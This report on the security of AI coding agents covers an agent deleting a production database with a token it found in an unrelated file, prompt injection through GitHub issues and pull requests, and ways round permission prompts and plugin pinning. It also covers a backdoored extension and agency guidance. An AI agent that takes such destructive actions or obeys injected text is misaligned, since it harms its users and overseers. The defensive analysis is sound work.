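In *'I broke something'*, Fadilpašić (2026) reports the Claude Code case, in which the agent also apologised afterwards. The number of files is a poor measure of the harm, because a software project can easily contain tens of thousands of files from downloaded packages, which a programmer can replace with one command. Losing 48,000 irreplaceable photographs would be much worse. The speed is more informative, since nobody can follow and interrupt a deletion that removes nearly 500 files a second.

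The television case would be the most serious of the four if the details are accurate. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, the agent had access to the production server, and the show could not air because months of work were lost. Such a loss would also require a backup failure, either because nobody had kept another copy of the finished edit or because the agent could delete that copy too.

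### Why these cases do not give a rate

A company cannot estimate how likely an accident is from a list of accidents alone. It would need to know how often agents worked with similar access and nothing went wrong, and people don't post about those cases. Dramatic cases also spread further than dull ones. If Crane had restored the previous day's backup in ten minutes, few people outside PocketOS would have heard about the deletion, even though the agent would have done the same thing.

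Two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's, record such incidents from published reports. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page lists the PocketOS deletion as incident 1469, with a summary that mentions the recovery. Both databases are useful for finding cases, but they can't supply a rate of incidents because they miss those that companies kept private. The 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* and Anthropic's figures for flagged sessions don't supply a rate either.

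Hosting companies are better placed to measure this because they can see every deletion on their systems and every request to reverse one. At present, though, they often can't tell whether a deletion was requested by a person, a script or an agent. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's API treated the agent's request as it would have treated one from a script or a build pipeline, because all of them may use the same kind of token. If agents had their own credentials, a hosting company could count how many of the agents' deletions customers later tried to undo, and compare that with the figure for people and scripts.

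## Coding agents in automated build pipelines

The PocketOS agent found its token in an unrelated file, whereas in a build pipeline the company gives the agent a token at the start of the job. If the project is public, a stranger may be able to start that job and write part of the text the agent reads.

### How a new issue starts an agent

GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for build pipelines, runs a job when something happens in a repository. The project's maintainers describe the job in a workflow file, which lists the triggering events and the steps to run. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish ready-made components, called actions, that add Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI as one of the steps. A project might use one to sort new issues, the reports in which users describe bugs or ask for features:

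1. Someone opens an issue, which triggers the job.
2. GitHub starts a temporary machine, called a runner.
3. The job receives a repository token, whose permissions determine whether it can label issues, post comments or change code. It also receives the stored secrets that the workflow file requests, such as the key that pays for the model.
4. The workflow gives the agent the maintainers' instructions and the issue's text, or tells it where to find the text.
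5. The agent does its work, and GitHub discards the machine.

Discarding the build machine removes any damage to its files, but it doesn't undo a change to the repository or recover a leaked key. Since nobody is there to answer a permission prompt, the maintainers have to decide in advance what the agent can do, and they may easily allow too much. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) reports that the default token for Claude Code's action can read and write code, issues, pull requests and workflow files, though an agent that sorts issues needs very little of that access.

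### Who writes what the agent reads

Anyone with a GitHub account can normally open an issue on a public repository, comment on an existing issue or propose a change. Open-source projects depend on these contributions, so they can't simply block strangers.

A pull request gives an outsider more ways to influence an agent than an issue does, because it contains files, and agents treat some files in a repository as instructions. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested eleven attack scenarios in live workflows with agents from four AI providers. The most serious weaknesses arose when an agent loaded configuration files from an unmerged pull request and gave them the same authority as the maintainers' instructions. Two of these attacks also worked on GitLab and Hugging Face.

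By default, the actions for Claude Code and Codex run only when the person who triggers them has write access to the repository. This keeps strangers from starting the agent, but the agent can still read what they write. For example, if a maintainer asks the agent to review a stranger's pull request, the maintainer passes the check and the agent reads the stranger's files.

The check can also fail. RyotaK found that an outsider's GitHub App, a kind of automated account, could trigger Claude Code on a public repository where nobody had installed the app. Claude Code's action accepted any such app, on the assumption that the repository's administrators had installed it. Anthropic used the action in the repository that holds the action's own code, so an attacker could have altered that code for every project that depends on it. Anthropic fixed the flaw in January 2026, four days after RyotaK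 reported it.

### Aikido's finding and the five Fortune 500 companies

In December 2025, Aikido Security described a risky pattern in GitHub and GitLab workflows that used Gemini CLI, Claude Code, Codex or GitHub's AI Inference. Daelman writes in *PromptPwnd* that these workflows put strangers' text into the prompt of an agent that had powerful tokens and tools for changing the repository.

Aikido's best evidence comes from Google's repository for Gemini CLI, where a workflow used an agent to sort new issues. The researchers tested a private copy with test credentials and got the agent to reveal them. This is good evidence that the workflow could have leaked Google's secrets, although Aikido never accessed any real ones. Google fixed the workflow within four days of hearing about the problem.

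Aikido's claim that the pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies is harder to assess. Daelman doesn't name the companies or explain how Aikido counted them, and says that only some of the workflows have confirmed exploit paths. CyberScoop reported that Aikido was withholding some evidence while it worked with Fortune 500 companies, which is responsible but prevents outsiders from checking the number. The Decoder's *AI agents in GitHub and GitLab workflows create new enterprise security risks* attributes the figure to tests, but Daelman describes only the test on Google's workflow in detail. Aikido may have found risky configurations at five companies without establishing that an attacker could have stolen anything from each.

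Daelman also warns about settings that let anyone trigger Claude Code or Codex. Only maintainers can turn these on, and they do so because an agent that sorts strangers' issues has to run when strangers open them. Anthropic's example workflow used such a setting, `allowed_non_write_users`, and RyotaK found that many projects had inherited the risk from it. RyotaK, who has reported around 50 vulnerabilities that let an attacker bypass Claude Code's permission system, advises against the setting even with narrow permissions.

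### Novee's five flaws in the vendors' own pipelines

In August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented five flaws at the Black Hat security conference, three in Claude Code and one each in Gemini CLI and Codex. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged tested each agent in its vendor's own repository with the default configuration, so the flaws can't be attributed to careless users.

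| Agent | Assumption that failed | Possible effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Code** | Checks on shell commands caught everything that could start another program | An attacker's code runs in the job | Anthropic removed the agent's shell access |
| **Claude Code** | Commands that only read were safe to run without approval | Stolen keys and tokens | Anthropic released another patch |
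| **Claude Code** | Requests to an approved website could not send data out | Stolen keys and tokens | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.163 |
| **Gemini CLI** | The working folder in an unattended run was trustworthy | Stolen tokens and tampered releases | Google made users configure trust explicitly |
| **Codex** | An instructions file was still trustworthy after an earlier stage could have changed it | Altered instructions for a stage with more rights | OpenAI isolated the stages |

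Meged found the three Claude Code flaws in sequence, each after Anthropic had patched the one before. In all five cases, the software treated something as safe in a situation where it no longer was. For example, letting the agent read files without asking may be reasonable on a programmer's own machine, but it can expose the company's keys in a pipeline where a stranger can influence the agent.

The Gemini CLI flaw had been public since April, when Google gave it the maximum severity score of 10.0. According to The Hacker News (2026), a stranger's files could load as Gemini CLI's configuration and run commands before its sandbox had started. Google said this affected only unattended runs. Witts describes another mistaken assumption, that a command could not reach secrets once they were removed from its environment. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that an attacker could then have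 compromised the software that Gemini CLI's users receive.

Underhill calls the flaws critical, but MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), the official record for the Claude Code flaw involving an approved website, rates that flaw medium, at 6.0. The score reflects data exposure but no effects on other systems, so it leaves out what an attacker could do elsewhere with a stolen key, which is often the main danger in a pipeline.

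The vendors fixed all five flaws before Novee published its findings, according to Mynavi News. However, people who update Claude Code manually still have to install the new version, according to GitLab's advisory. OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and documented the instructions file as untrusted, but Underhill warns that companies with similar workflows may still be vulnerable. These companies would have to separate the stages themselves.

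### How common risky workflows are

The best measurement comes from *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026). Its tool traces text written by outsiders into a model's prompt, and from the model's output into later commands. The tool flagged 519 of 13,392 workflows, and manual review confirmed that 496 were exploitable, or 3.7% of the total. In 86.5% of these cases, the outsiders' text came from issue titles and descriptions.

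The risk varied greatly between actions. The shares below are calculated from the study's counts.

| Action | Workflows in the sample | Confirmed exploitable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GitHub AI Inference** | 795 | 393 | 49% |
| **Gemini CLI** | 244 | 31 | 13% |
| **Codex** | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| **Claude Code** | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |

Only the actions for Claude Code and Codex check for write access by default, which probably explains much of the difference. Just 21 of the 1,033 actions that Wang and colleagues examined let maintainers control who can trigger them. Maintainers had added an effective check to only 56 of 881 workflows where outsiders' text could reach a prompt or a later command.

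The Claude Code figure is probably too low, however. The tool looks for issue text that the workflow passes to the agent, so it would presumably miss a workflow that passes only the issue number and lets the agent fetch the text. Anthropic's own issue-sorting workflow worked this way, and RyotaK still got the agent to leak secrets. Wang and colleagues recommend passing only the number as a safer design, but this offers limited protection because the model still reads the stranger's text.

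"Exploitable" also covers a wide range of harm. In 79% of the confirmed cases, an attacker could change something on GitHub, though the change might be only a wrong label or an unwanted comment. In 62%, an attacker could influence commands or other tools. GitHub AI Inference, which accounts for most of the cases, usually doesn't act as an agent but returns text for a later step to use.

Many of the vulnerable workflows may not be in use. Of the 343 previously unreported ones, 156 were in repositories with no stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) and no recorded successful run. The sample also omits many active workflows. The security company Wiz, in *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, counted more than 12,000 public workflows for Claude Code's action alone. The 3.7% is therefore a rough estimate for public projects, and it doesn't apply to private repositories,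 where strangers normally can't open issues.

### A real attack on Cline

Isbarov and colleagues, Aikido and Novee demonstrated attacks without harming anyone. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* says that nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation of the flaws Novee demonstrated when they became public.

Attackers have used the same kind of weakness, though. RyotaK reports that on 17 February 2026, someone exploited a misconfigured workflow at Cline, which makes an AI coding agent. Wang and colleagues, citing an analysis by the security company Snyk, describe how text in an issue manipulated an agent, and how a tampered cache (files that jobs save and reuse) then compromised the job that releases Cline's software. This allowed an outsider to publish a package without authorisation. The agent that read the issues didn't need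 permission to publish, because the release job trusted cached files that the agent could influence.

### Splitting an issue-sorting job

Wiz advises companies to limit the damage that a successful injection can do. Issue sorting suits this approach because the useful result is a single word. Suppose a project wants to label each new issue `bug`, `feature`, `question` or `documentation`. It can divide the job in two:

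- **The reading stage** runs the agent on the issue's text. It holds no secrets, can't change the repository and returns one label.
- **The writing stage** is a short script with no model. Its token can edit issues. The script applies the returned label if it exactly matches one of the four, and otherwise leaves the issue for a person.

In this example, a stranger reports a broken login button and hides instructions for the agent in the report. The table compares this design with a single job that has secrets and write access.

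| What the hidden instructions ask for | Single job | Split job |
|---|---|---|
| **Publish the job's keys** | May succeed | Fails, because the agent has none |
| **Change code or other issues** | May succeed, if the token allows it | Fails, because the agent can't write |
| **Return a command instead of a label** | May run, if a later step doesn't check it | Fails, because the script rejects it |
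| **Choose the wrong label** | May succeed | May succeed |

A wrong label is usually just a nuisance, but some projects use labels to approve the start of another job. The list of labels the agent can apply must not include any of these approval labels. The script should also take the issue's number from GitHub instead of from the agent, because otherwise hidden instructions could cause other issues to be relabeled.

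Keeping all secrets out of the reading stage is difficult because the agent needs a key to use the model. A company can store that key in a proxy outside the machine, much as Anthropic protects the GitHub token in its hosted sessions. If it can't, it should use a separate key with a low spending limit. Either way, strangers can run up costs by opening many issues.

The split also fails if the stages share files that the agent can change. The stages shared a folder in the Codex flaw, and the jobs shared a cache at Cline. Only the label should pass from one stage to the other.

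Wang and colleagues classed OpenAI's own issue-sorting workflow for Codex as vulnerable, even though it was split into two jobs. In the simplified version they published, anyone could trigger the agent, and the second job applied whatever labels Codex returned without checking them against a fixed list. OpenAI acknowledged the report.

The split creates extra work for the maintainers, who have to look after two stages and update the list whenever they add a label. It also makes the agent less useful, because it can't ask for a missing error message, close a duplicate or propose a fix. A fixed list can't cover comments or code, so a person would have to read those before anything with write access used them. A project that receives five issues a week may be better off labelling them by hand.

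## Plugins, extensions and repositories that compromise coding agents

On 29 October 2026, attackers put tampered versions of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the online marketplace for Cursor, an AI code editor. The extension is an add-on that lets programmers use Claude Code inside the editor. The tampered versions were available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received one.

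The attackers' code ran as part of the extension, with the programmer's own rights, so they didn't have to fool a model or get past a permission prompt. Permission rules, auto mode and the sandbox apply to the agent's actions, and they didn't cover this code because Claude Code never handled it as a tool call.

Attackers also spread two worms through software packages in May and June 2026. Researchers demonstrated three related flaws, in which an agent loaded the wrong plugin, started programs that a project had chosen, or asked the user to approve a change to the wrong file. In all of these cases, even a careful user and a well-behaved model could let the attacker in, because the software or description they relied on was false. The researchers work for companies that sell security products, but the affected vendors fixed most of the flaws they reported.

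### What the tampered extension did

The tampered versions of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, carried the real extension's identifier, and Cursor's marketplace delivered them like any other release. In Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), Ax Sharma of Manifold Security points out that "checking the publisher name doesn't help when the publisher is real".

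According to Phorion, the security company that analysed the extension, the malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded it, before the programmer had clicked on anything. It tried to do four things:

1. It sent the attackers details of the computer and its user, including the user's name, Git email address and public IP address.
2. It added the attackers' key to the list of keys that can log in through SSH, a standard way to control a computer remotely.
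3. It opened a connection to the attackers' server, through which they could connect back to the machine.
4. It installed start-up items, so that the connection would return after a restart.

The details also included the names of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials. Environment variables are settings that programs read from the operating system, and programmers often keep keys in them. The code didn't send the keys themselves. But Phorion's chief executive, Calum Hall, notes that the attackers could tell from the names which machines held valuable credentials and were worth targeting first.

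On most machines, the attackers probably couldn't log in remotely. Cursor's *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, the Japanese version of its security notice, attributes this to errors in the malicious code. Turning on SSH also requires administrator rights, which the extension normally lacked. But on a Mac where the owner had already turned on remote login, the attackers' key would have worked.

The other steps did not depend on SSH. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that the code still added the key, installed the start-up items and sent the details. The key and the start-up items remain after the user uninstalls the extension, so Cursor advised affected users to disconnect the machine, remove both, and consider rebuilding the whole system. It also told them to replace every credential the machine could reach, because an attacker who logged in could have read credentials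 that the code hadn't sent.

### How many people it reached

The figure of 5,000 is an upper limit. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, quotes Cursor as saying that "at most 5,000 users" requested the cached versions in question that day and "potentially received the malicious build". Cursor's first announcement was worded less carefully, and Reuters' *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026) said the incident affected up to 5,000 users. Neither version gives the number of computers that ran the code or that the attackers entered.

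Early reports also named the wrong store. Phorion first said it had found the extension on Open VSX, an open-source marketplace that supplies several editors, including Cursor and its competitor Windsurf. If that had been true, many more people would have had to check their machines. Menow's *Claude Code : deux versions piégées sur Cursor* reports that Phorion corrected the store's name on 31 October and added version 2.1.312, which its first report had missed. Cursor's later investigation found that the attackers had not compromised Open VSX.

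Anthropic's account comes mostly through Microsoft, which published its own analysis of the code on 30 October. Anthropic told Microsoft that its systems had not been compromised and that it had not made the package. Microsoft found no malicious version in its own extension store or on npm, the public JavaScript package store that also distributes Claude Code. Anthropic's account is second-hand, but it fits Cursor's, and Cursor would have had little reason to take the blame for a breach at Anthropic.

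### How a read-only key led to the marketplace

Cursor published its findings on 13 November. Together with a statement from Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, they give this sequence:

1. On 23 October, a cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' machines had a security problem. The next day, attackers used it to get into Fireworks' development systems, according to the Russian business magazine Инк.
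2. The attackers obtained a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks. It only allowed them to read from a storage area that the two companies shared.
3. That storage held records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025, and some of the records contained readable credentials.
4. With those credentials, the attackers got into several online tools that Cursor used internally. They came away with source code that was not in production, customer support data and more credentials.
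5. On 29 October, they used one of the stolen credentials to place the tampered extension in the cache from which the marketplace served its downloads.

Giving the supplier a read-only key followed the principle of least privilege, but the key was dangerous because the files it could read contained other keys. Session records are especially likely to contain keys, since a coding agent's log may include whatever its commands print and whatever the user pastes into the conversation. A company that limits an agent's access to credentials therefore also needs to know who keeps the agent's logs, for how long, and who else receives them.

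The records came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, the setting that stops Cursor from using their data for training. According to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, Cursor estimates that the exposed records concerned less than 0.05% of users, and the exposed credentials less than 0.01% of customers. These small percentages are a poor measure of the danger, because the attackers needed only a few working credentials to continue.

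TecnoAndroid reports that Cursor had noticed unusual activity, revoked the Fireworks key and replaced exposed credentials, but the attackers already held a credential that let them alter the marketplace. Cursor may have missed it because it is hard to find every credential in a large collection of conversations. After discovering the tampered extension, Cursor took the marketplace offline, had the attackers' server shut down, and rebuilt the marketplace. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* dates the last malicious activity that Cursor detected to 1 November.

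The breach at Fireworks also hurt other companies. Uber notified almost 150,000 drivers that someone had stolen their personal data, and Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, said the incident affected less than 1% of its workspaces.

If the editor had checked each download against a digital signature that only Anthropic could produce, a file replaced by someone who controlled Cursor's cache would have failed the check. A marketplace signature would protect less, because an attacker who gets far enough into the marketplace may be able to sign files too.

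### Plugin4Shell: agents that didn't check which version they had fetched

Plugins add tools and instructions to an agent. A marketplace can pin a plugin to one version to stop it from changing after review. The marketplace identifies that version by a hash, a long code calculated from the version's contents and history, so any change to the plugin produces a different hash.

In May 2026, AIR, which sells a plugin marketplace and a security filter for agents, found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested a plugin's pinned version but did not check that they had received it. An attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could make them fetch different code while the pin still showed the reviewed version. AIR called the flaw Plugin4Shell.

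Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so the replacement could reach existing users without a new installation when the marketplace next moved the pin to a newer version. The malicious plugin would then have the same access as the employee running the agent.

Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* gives the vendors' responses as of September 2026. The last column shows what those responses mean for a company in December.

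| Agent | Vendor's response | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Code** | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 | Safe from this flaw on that version or a later one |
| **Codex** | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 | Safe from this flaw on that version or a later one |
| **GitHub Copilot** | Microsoft had not released a fix | Exposed, unless Microsoft has fixed it since September |
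| **Gemini CLI** | Google retired the product without a fix | Existing installations remain exposed |

Google advises Gemini CLI users to move to Antigravity, its newer agent. Antigravity has no plugin pinning, so this attack has nothing to bypass there. But a company also can't pin a reviewed plugin to keep it from changing, so it should find out what Antigravity does instead.

The version of the flaw in Claude Code, Codex and Copilot works only if the server that hosts the plugin accepts a certain kind of name. GitHub rejects such names, but Bitbucket, another code-hosting service, accepts them, as do servers that companies run themselves. AIR therefore overstates the exposure when it says that anyone who installed marketplace plugins in a major coding agent was exposed. Many plugins are presumably on GitHub, so far fewer people were probably at risk than used these agents with plugins.

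An attacker also needs control of a plugin that people use, and AIR has some evidence that this is achievable. In earlier research, a plugin AIR built spread to more than 26,000 agents before it was removed. AIR also found 925 skills (sets of instructions for agents) that their original maintainers no longer controlled and that had reached 134,000 agents.

AIR concludes that the whole chain is "proven end to end". It demonstrated working attacks on all four agents and separately showed that plugins and skills can spread or change hands, but this is not evidence that criminals have combined the two. Its claim that Plugin4Shell is the first supply-chain vulnerability in AI agents is also doubtful, because an attacker had already used an issue-sorting agent to reach Cline's release process in February.

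AIR's advice to update the agent is sound, because the agent lacked the check. AIR says that no marketplace can guarantee the protection by itself, but also that companies using AIR's own marketplace and filter were not affected. Both statements may be true if the filter blocks the replaced code, but a buyer should ask for a demonstration.

### GhostApproval: the approved file and the changed file

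Plugin4Shell could mislead a reviewer about the code in a plugin. In GhostApproval, which the security company Wiz disclosed in July 2026, the agent asked the user for permission to change one file, but the approved edit changed another.

The problem involved symbolic links, which can look like ordinary settings files in a project but lead to files elsewhere on the computer. If the approval request shows only the link's name, even an attentive user with no approval fatigue will approve the wrong change.

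Amazon, Cursor and Google treated GhostApproval as a flaw and fixed it. Anthropic disagreed because the user had already said they trusted the folder. However, later versions of Claude Code do work out where such links lead.

Anthropic's argument is reasonable, because someone who trusts a malicious project has already lost much of their protection. The project's tests, for example, can also contain hidden harmful code that runs when the agent runs the tests. If every consequence of trusting a malicious project counted as a flaw in the agent, the vendor would never run out of flaws to fix.

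But in Manual mode, Claude Code asks separately before it writes outside the project's folder, so trusting the folder evidently does not cover the rest of the disk. A link that leads outside the folder gets around that limit. Users also confirm their trust in a folder only once, while its contents change each time they download a colleague's work or an outsider's pull request, so a link may arrive months later. Amazon, Cursor and Google therefore have the better case, because users approve a particular change at a permission prompt, and their approval is worthless if the prompt names the wrong file.

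The disagreement matters less now that Claude Code resolves the links, but a vendor's classification of a flaw can still affect how soon customers install the fix. Many companies install security fixes quickly and leave other updates for later, so they may take much longer to install a fix that the vendor doesn't label as security-related.

The software should resolve the link and show the real destination in the prompt. This is a better fix than warning users about links, because the software can determine where a link leads, which users would otherwise have to investigate themselves. Commey's ZTAC prototype works on the same principle.

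### The Codex flaw: a project that starts its own programs

A project can also cause harm before the agent proposes any edit. In 2025, the security company Check Point found that Codex could load configuration from the project a programmer had opened. This configuration could include a list of MCP servers, which Codex started without asking. If someone downloaded a malicious project and opened Codex in it, an attacker's code could therefore run before they typed a request.

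OpenAI fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-61260, in August 2025, and Check Point published it that December. Codex had treated its configuration as the user's own, although whoever wrote the project could have written it. Google made a similar mistake with Gemini CLI's unattended runs.

The Codex sandbox would have been a poor defence, because it doesn't cover MCP servers. A better safeguard is to ask users whether they trust a project before loading any setting that can start a program. Claude Code does this for a project's allow rules. Users still have to judge whether the project deserves trust, which is difficult if they have just downloaded it to find out what it does.

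### Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma: worms that used assistants' settings

Check Point demonstrated what a malicious project could do. In 2026, attackers used coding assistants' configuration files in two real package worm campaigns, Mini Shai-Hulud in May and Miasma in June. A package worm typically steals credentials from computers that install an infected package, then uses them to publish infected versions of other packages. A programmer who maintains a popular package can therefore unwittingly spread the worm to many others.

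A worm can use configuration files to make an assistant run a program automatically. In Claude Code, for example, a harmful hook would run before a tool call, just as a company's protective hook does. If a worm leaves a harmful hook in a project, the assistant may run the attacker's program the next time someone works there, even after the infected package is removed. Colleagues who never installed the package can also get the file with the repository.

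Claude Code and Codex both protect their configuration from the agent, but these protections don't stop a worm in a program that someone starts separately. When Codex installs a package inside its sandbox, the package can't change the settings in the project's `.codex` folder. If the programmer installs the same package from an ordinary terminal, the sandbox doesn't apply. Claude Code's list of protected paths has a similar limit because it restricts only what the agent writes.

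This is one reason to review changes to an assistant's settings as carefully as changes to code. A new settings file determines which programs will run on every colleague's machine, but in a large pull request it may look like a personal preference.

### Which precautions would have worked

No single precaution covers all five cases. The table compares three that a company can take without waiting for its vendors.

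| Case | Waiting two days before installing updates | Comparing the code with a trusted copy | Working in a container with few credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tampered extension** | Avoids it, since Cursor removed the versions the same day | Detects it | Limits the damage, if the extension runs in the container too |
| **Plugin4Shell** | Helps only if somebody notices the replacement in time | Detects it, if the copy is the reviewed version | Limits what the plugin can reach |
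| **GhostApproval** | No effect | No effect | Keeps links from reaching files outside the container |
| **Codex configuration flaw** | No effect | No effect, because the settings really do belong to the project | Limits what the started programs can reach |
| **Package worms** | Helps if somebody discovers the worm in time | Detects a changed copy, but not a version published with the maintainer's stolen credential | Leaves the worm less to steal and fewer ways to spread |

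The container is the only one of the three that helps in every row, because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack. But it has to hold few credentials, because a worm could use the company's publishing keys to spread if they were inside.

A company that delayed every update by a month would have avoided the tampered extension, but it would also have stayed exposed to Plugin4Shell for a month after Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed it. Delaying routine releases briefly and installing security fixes sooner would avoid most of this problem, provided that someone reads the release notes. The security fixes would still need a check on where the download came from, because attackers can label a malicious version as an urgent fix.

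## Security guidance for organisations that adopt agents

Between October 2025 and October 2026, government agencies and industry groups published several guides to securing AI agents, none of them binding. Most of the advice applies long-established computer security practices, such as narrow permissions and protected logs, to software that chooses its own actions.

### The main guides and their status

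- **Joint guidance, 1 May 2026:** The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, is the most detailed guide. It tells organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.
- **Agent identity, 27 October 2026:** Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, sets out ten principles from NIST, the US standards agency. They treat each agent as an identity of its own, with access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet all ten, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.
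- **Incident practices, 16 October 2026:** NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for companies that train and test highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. It asks them to limit what agents can reach and to practise responding when an agent exceeds its task.
- **Singapore's framework, 22 January 2026:** It asks organisations to limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls and enable users to act responsibly, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) summarises. Singapore updated it on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.
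- **List of risks, 10 December 2025:** OWASP (2025), an open-source security community, drew on more than 100 contributors for its list of the ten main risks in agentic applications. One of them is that people trust an agent's output enough to approve something dangerous, according to felipepenha, in *OWASP Top 10 Agentic*.

Voluntary guidance doesn't replace a company's existing legal duties. Organisations in Singapore remain legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents they buy, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. In *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects compliance demands to increase and advises clients to keep records of how they have reduced their risks.

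The most sensible reading of the joint guidance is that companies should start with harmless tasks and add riskier ones only as they learn how the agent behaves. Taken literally, the guidance would rule out many deployments companies already have, since customer records are sensitive and production systems are not low-risk. But it also recommends expanding an agent's access in phases, and it recommends human approval and special credentials for high-impact actions, which a company wouldn't need if its agents did only low-risk work.

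The guides also differ on how new the problem is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that existing security frameworks were not designed for the challenges agents pose, while the six agencies want companies to manage agents within those frameworks. The agencies' approach is more practical for most companies, because the team that already controls accounts and backups can apply the same controls to agents.

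### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

The joint guidance includes an invented example of a procurement agent with broad access to an organisation's finances, email and contracts. The organisation checks the agent's permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker later compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and gains the agent's rights to change contracts and approve payments. The logs show a trusted agent apparently doing its job, so nobody notices for some time.

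An agent with a separate identity has its own account and cryptographic key, and a registry records which roles it may perform. Other systems check the key and refuse any agent that is not in the registry. In the example, a separate identity would have made it easier to limit the agent's role and cut off its access, though it would not have kept the attacker out.

Many agents use an employee's login. Writing for NIST, Fisher (2026) warned in *Back to the Future* that this makes it hard to tell whether the person or the agent acted, as @IT reports in *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*. An agent that works for an employee therefore needs its own identity and a record of who delegated the task.

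Credentials should also be narrow and short-lived. A credential service can issue a token that covers only the records and actions needed for one task and expires when the task ends. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want systems to check permissions at each request, because an approval given at start-up may no longer be right after someone compromises a tool.

Expiry mainly protects against forgotten keys. If PocketOS's token had expired after the domain work the company created it for, it would not have worked when the agent found it. But the deletion took nine seconds, so even a token that lasts one minute needs narrow permissions.

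A stolen token is less useful if the service also requires the sender to prove possession of a key that only the rightful holder has. @IT mentions DPoP, a standard that works this way. DPoP offers little protection against prompt injection, because an agent that follows an attacker's instructions still holds both the token and the key.

### Limits on connections, actions and updates

A company can restrict an agent's outgoing connections by sending all its traffic through a gateway that allows only approved destinations. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a strict list where possible, and monitoring of the traffic that passes through. Data can still leave through an approved site.

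Confirmation for irreversible actions holds each request until a person approves it. The joint guidance says that the system's designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, because an agent could exempt itself if it made this decision. Its examples of such actions are system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. Requiring approval for network connections is a poor choice for most coding agents, because they make connections so often that people would soon approve them out of habit.

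According to @IT, NIST's August post compares approval fatigue to the effect of too many login confirmations on people's phones, and says that relying on approvals can weaken accountability. It describes an alternative called a "flight plan", in which people approve a range of actions in advance and the software stops the agent if it goes outside that range. Claude Code's managed settings are similar, but they usually apply to many tasks, whereas a flight plan could be specific to one.

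For updates, the joint guidance recommends a list of approved tools and versions that the company verifies regularly. The software that installs a tool must compare what it receives with the approved version, which four major coding agents failed to do in Plugin4Shell. A company should also be able to return to the previous version. A vendor can change an agent's behaviour with a new model or a different default, as Anthropic did when it made auto mode the default. The company should repeat its tests after those changes too.

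### Logs and a tested way to revoke access

A useful log entry identifies the agent, the person it was working for, the action, the record affected and the time. Suppose an agent emails a confidential price to a supplier. The log should show which agent sent it, which buyer had assigned the task, and which message the agent had read just before. Without a record of that message, an investigator might not be able to tell prompt injection from an ordinary mistake.

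The agent must not be able to change its own log. In another example from the joint guidance, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has broad write access, so it does both. The guidance recommends isolating agents from the logs and holding any request to delete them until a person has reviewed it. NIST also wants a tamper-evident record, in which investigators can detect later changes.

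The agencies concede that agents produce very large, repetitive logs that are hard to get useful information from. Logs may also contain credentials, as the records stolen from Fireworks did, so a company has to restrict who can read them and remove secrets before storage.

To revoke an agent's access, the company must stop the agent's program, cancel its credentials at every service that accepts them, and stop any scheduled jobs or other agents it started. The company needs a complete list of these, because one missed credential can be enough for an attacker, as it was in the Cursor breach.

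The October practices recommend drills, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised in July that organisations should be able to interrupt or halt an agent. In a simple drill, the security team pretends someone has stolen a test agent's credentials, revokes them, and measures how long each service still accepts them. The team should also check what else stops working. If several agents share one credential, revoking it stops all of them, and a manager may hesitate to do that during an attack.

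### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a design rule for limiting the damage from prompt injection. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
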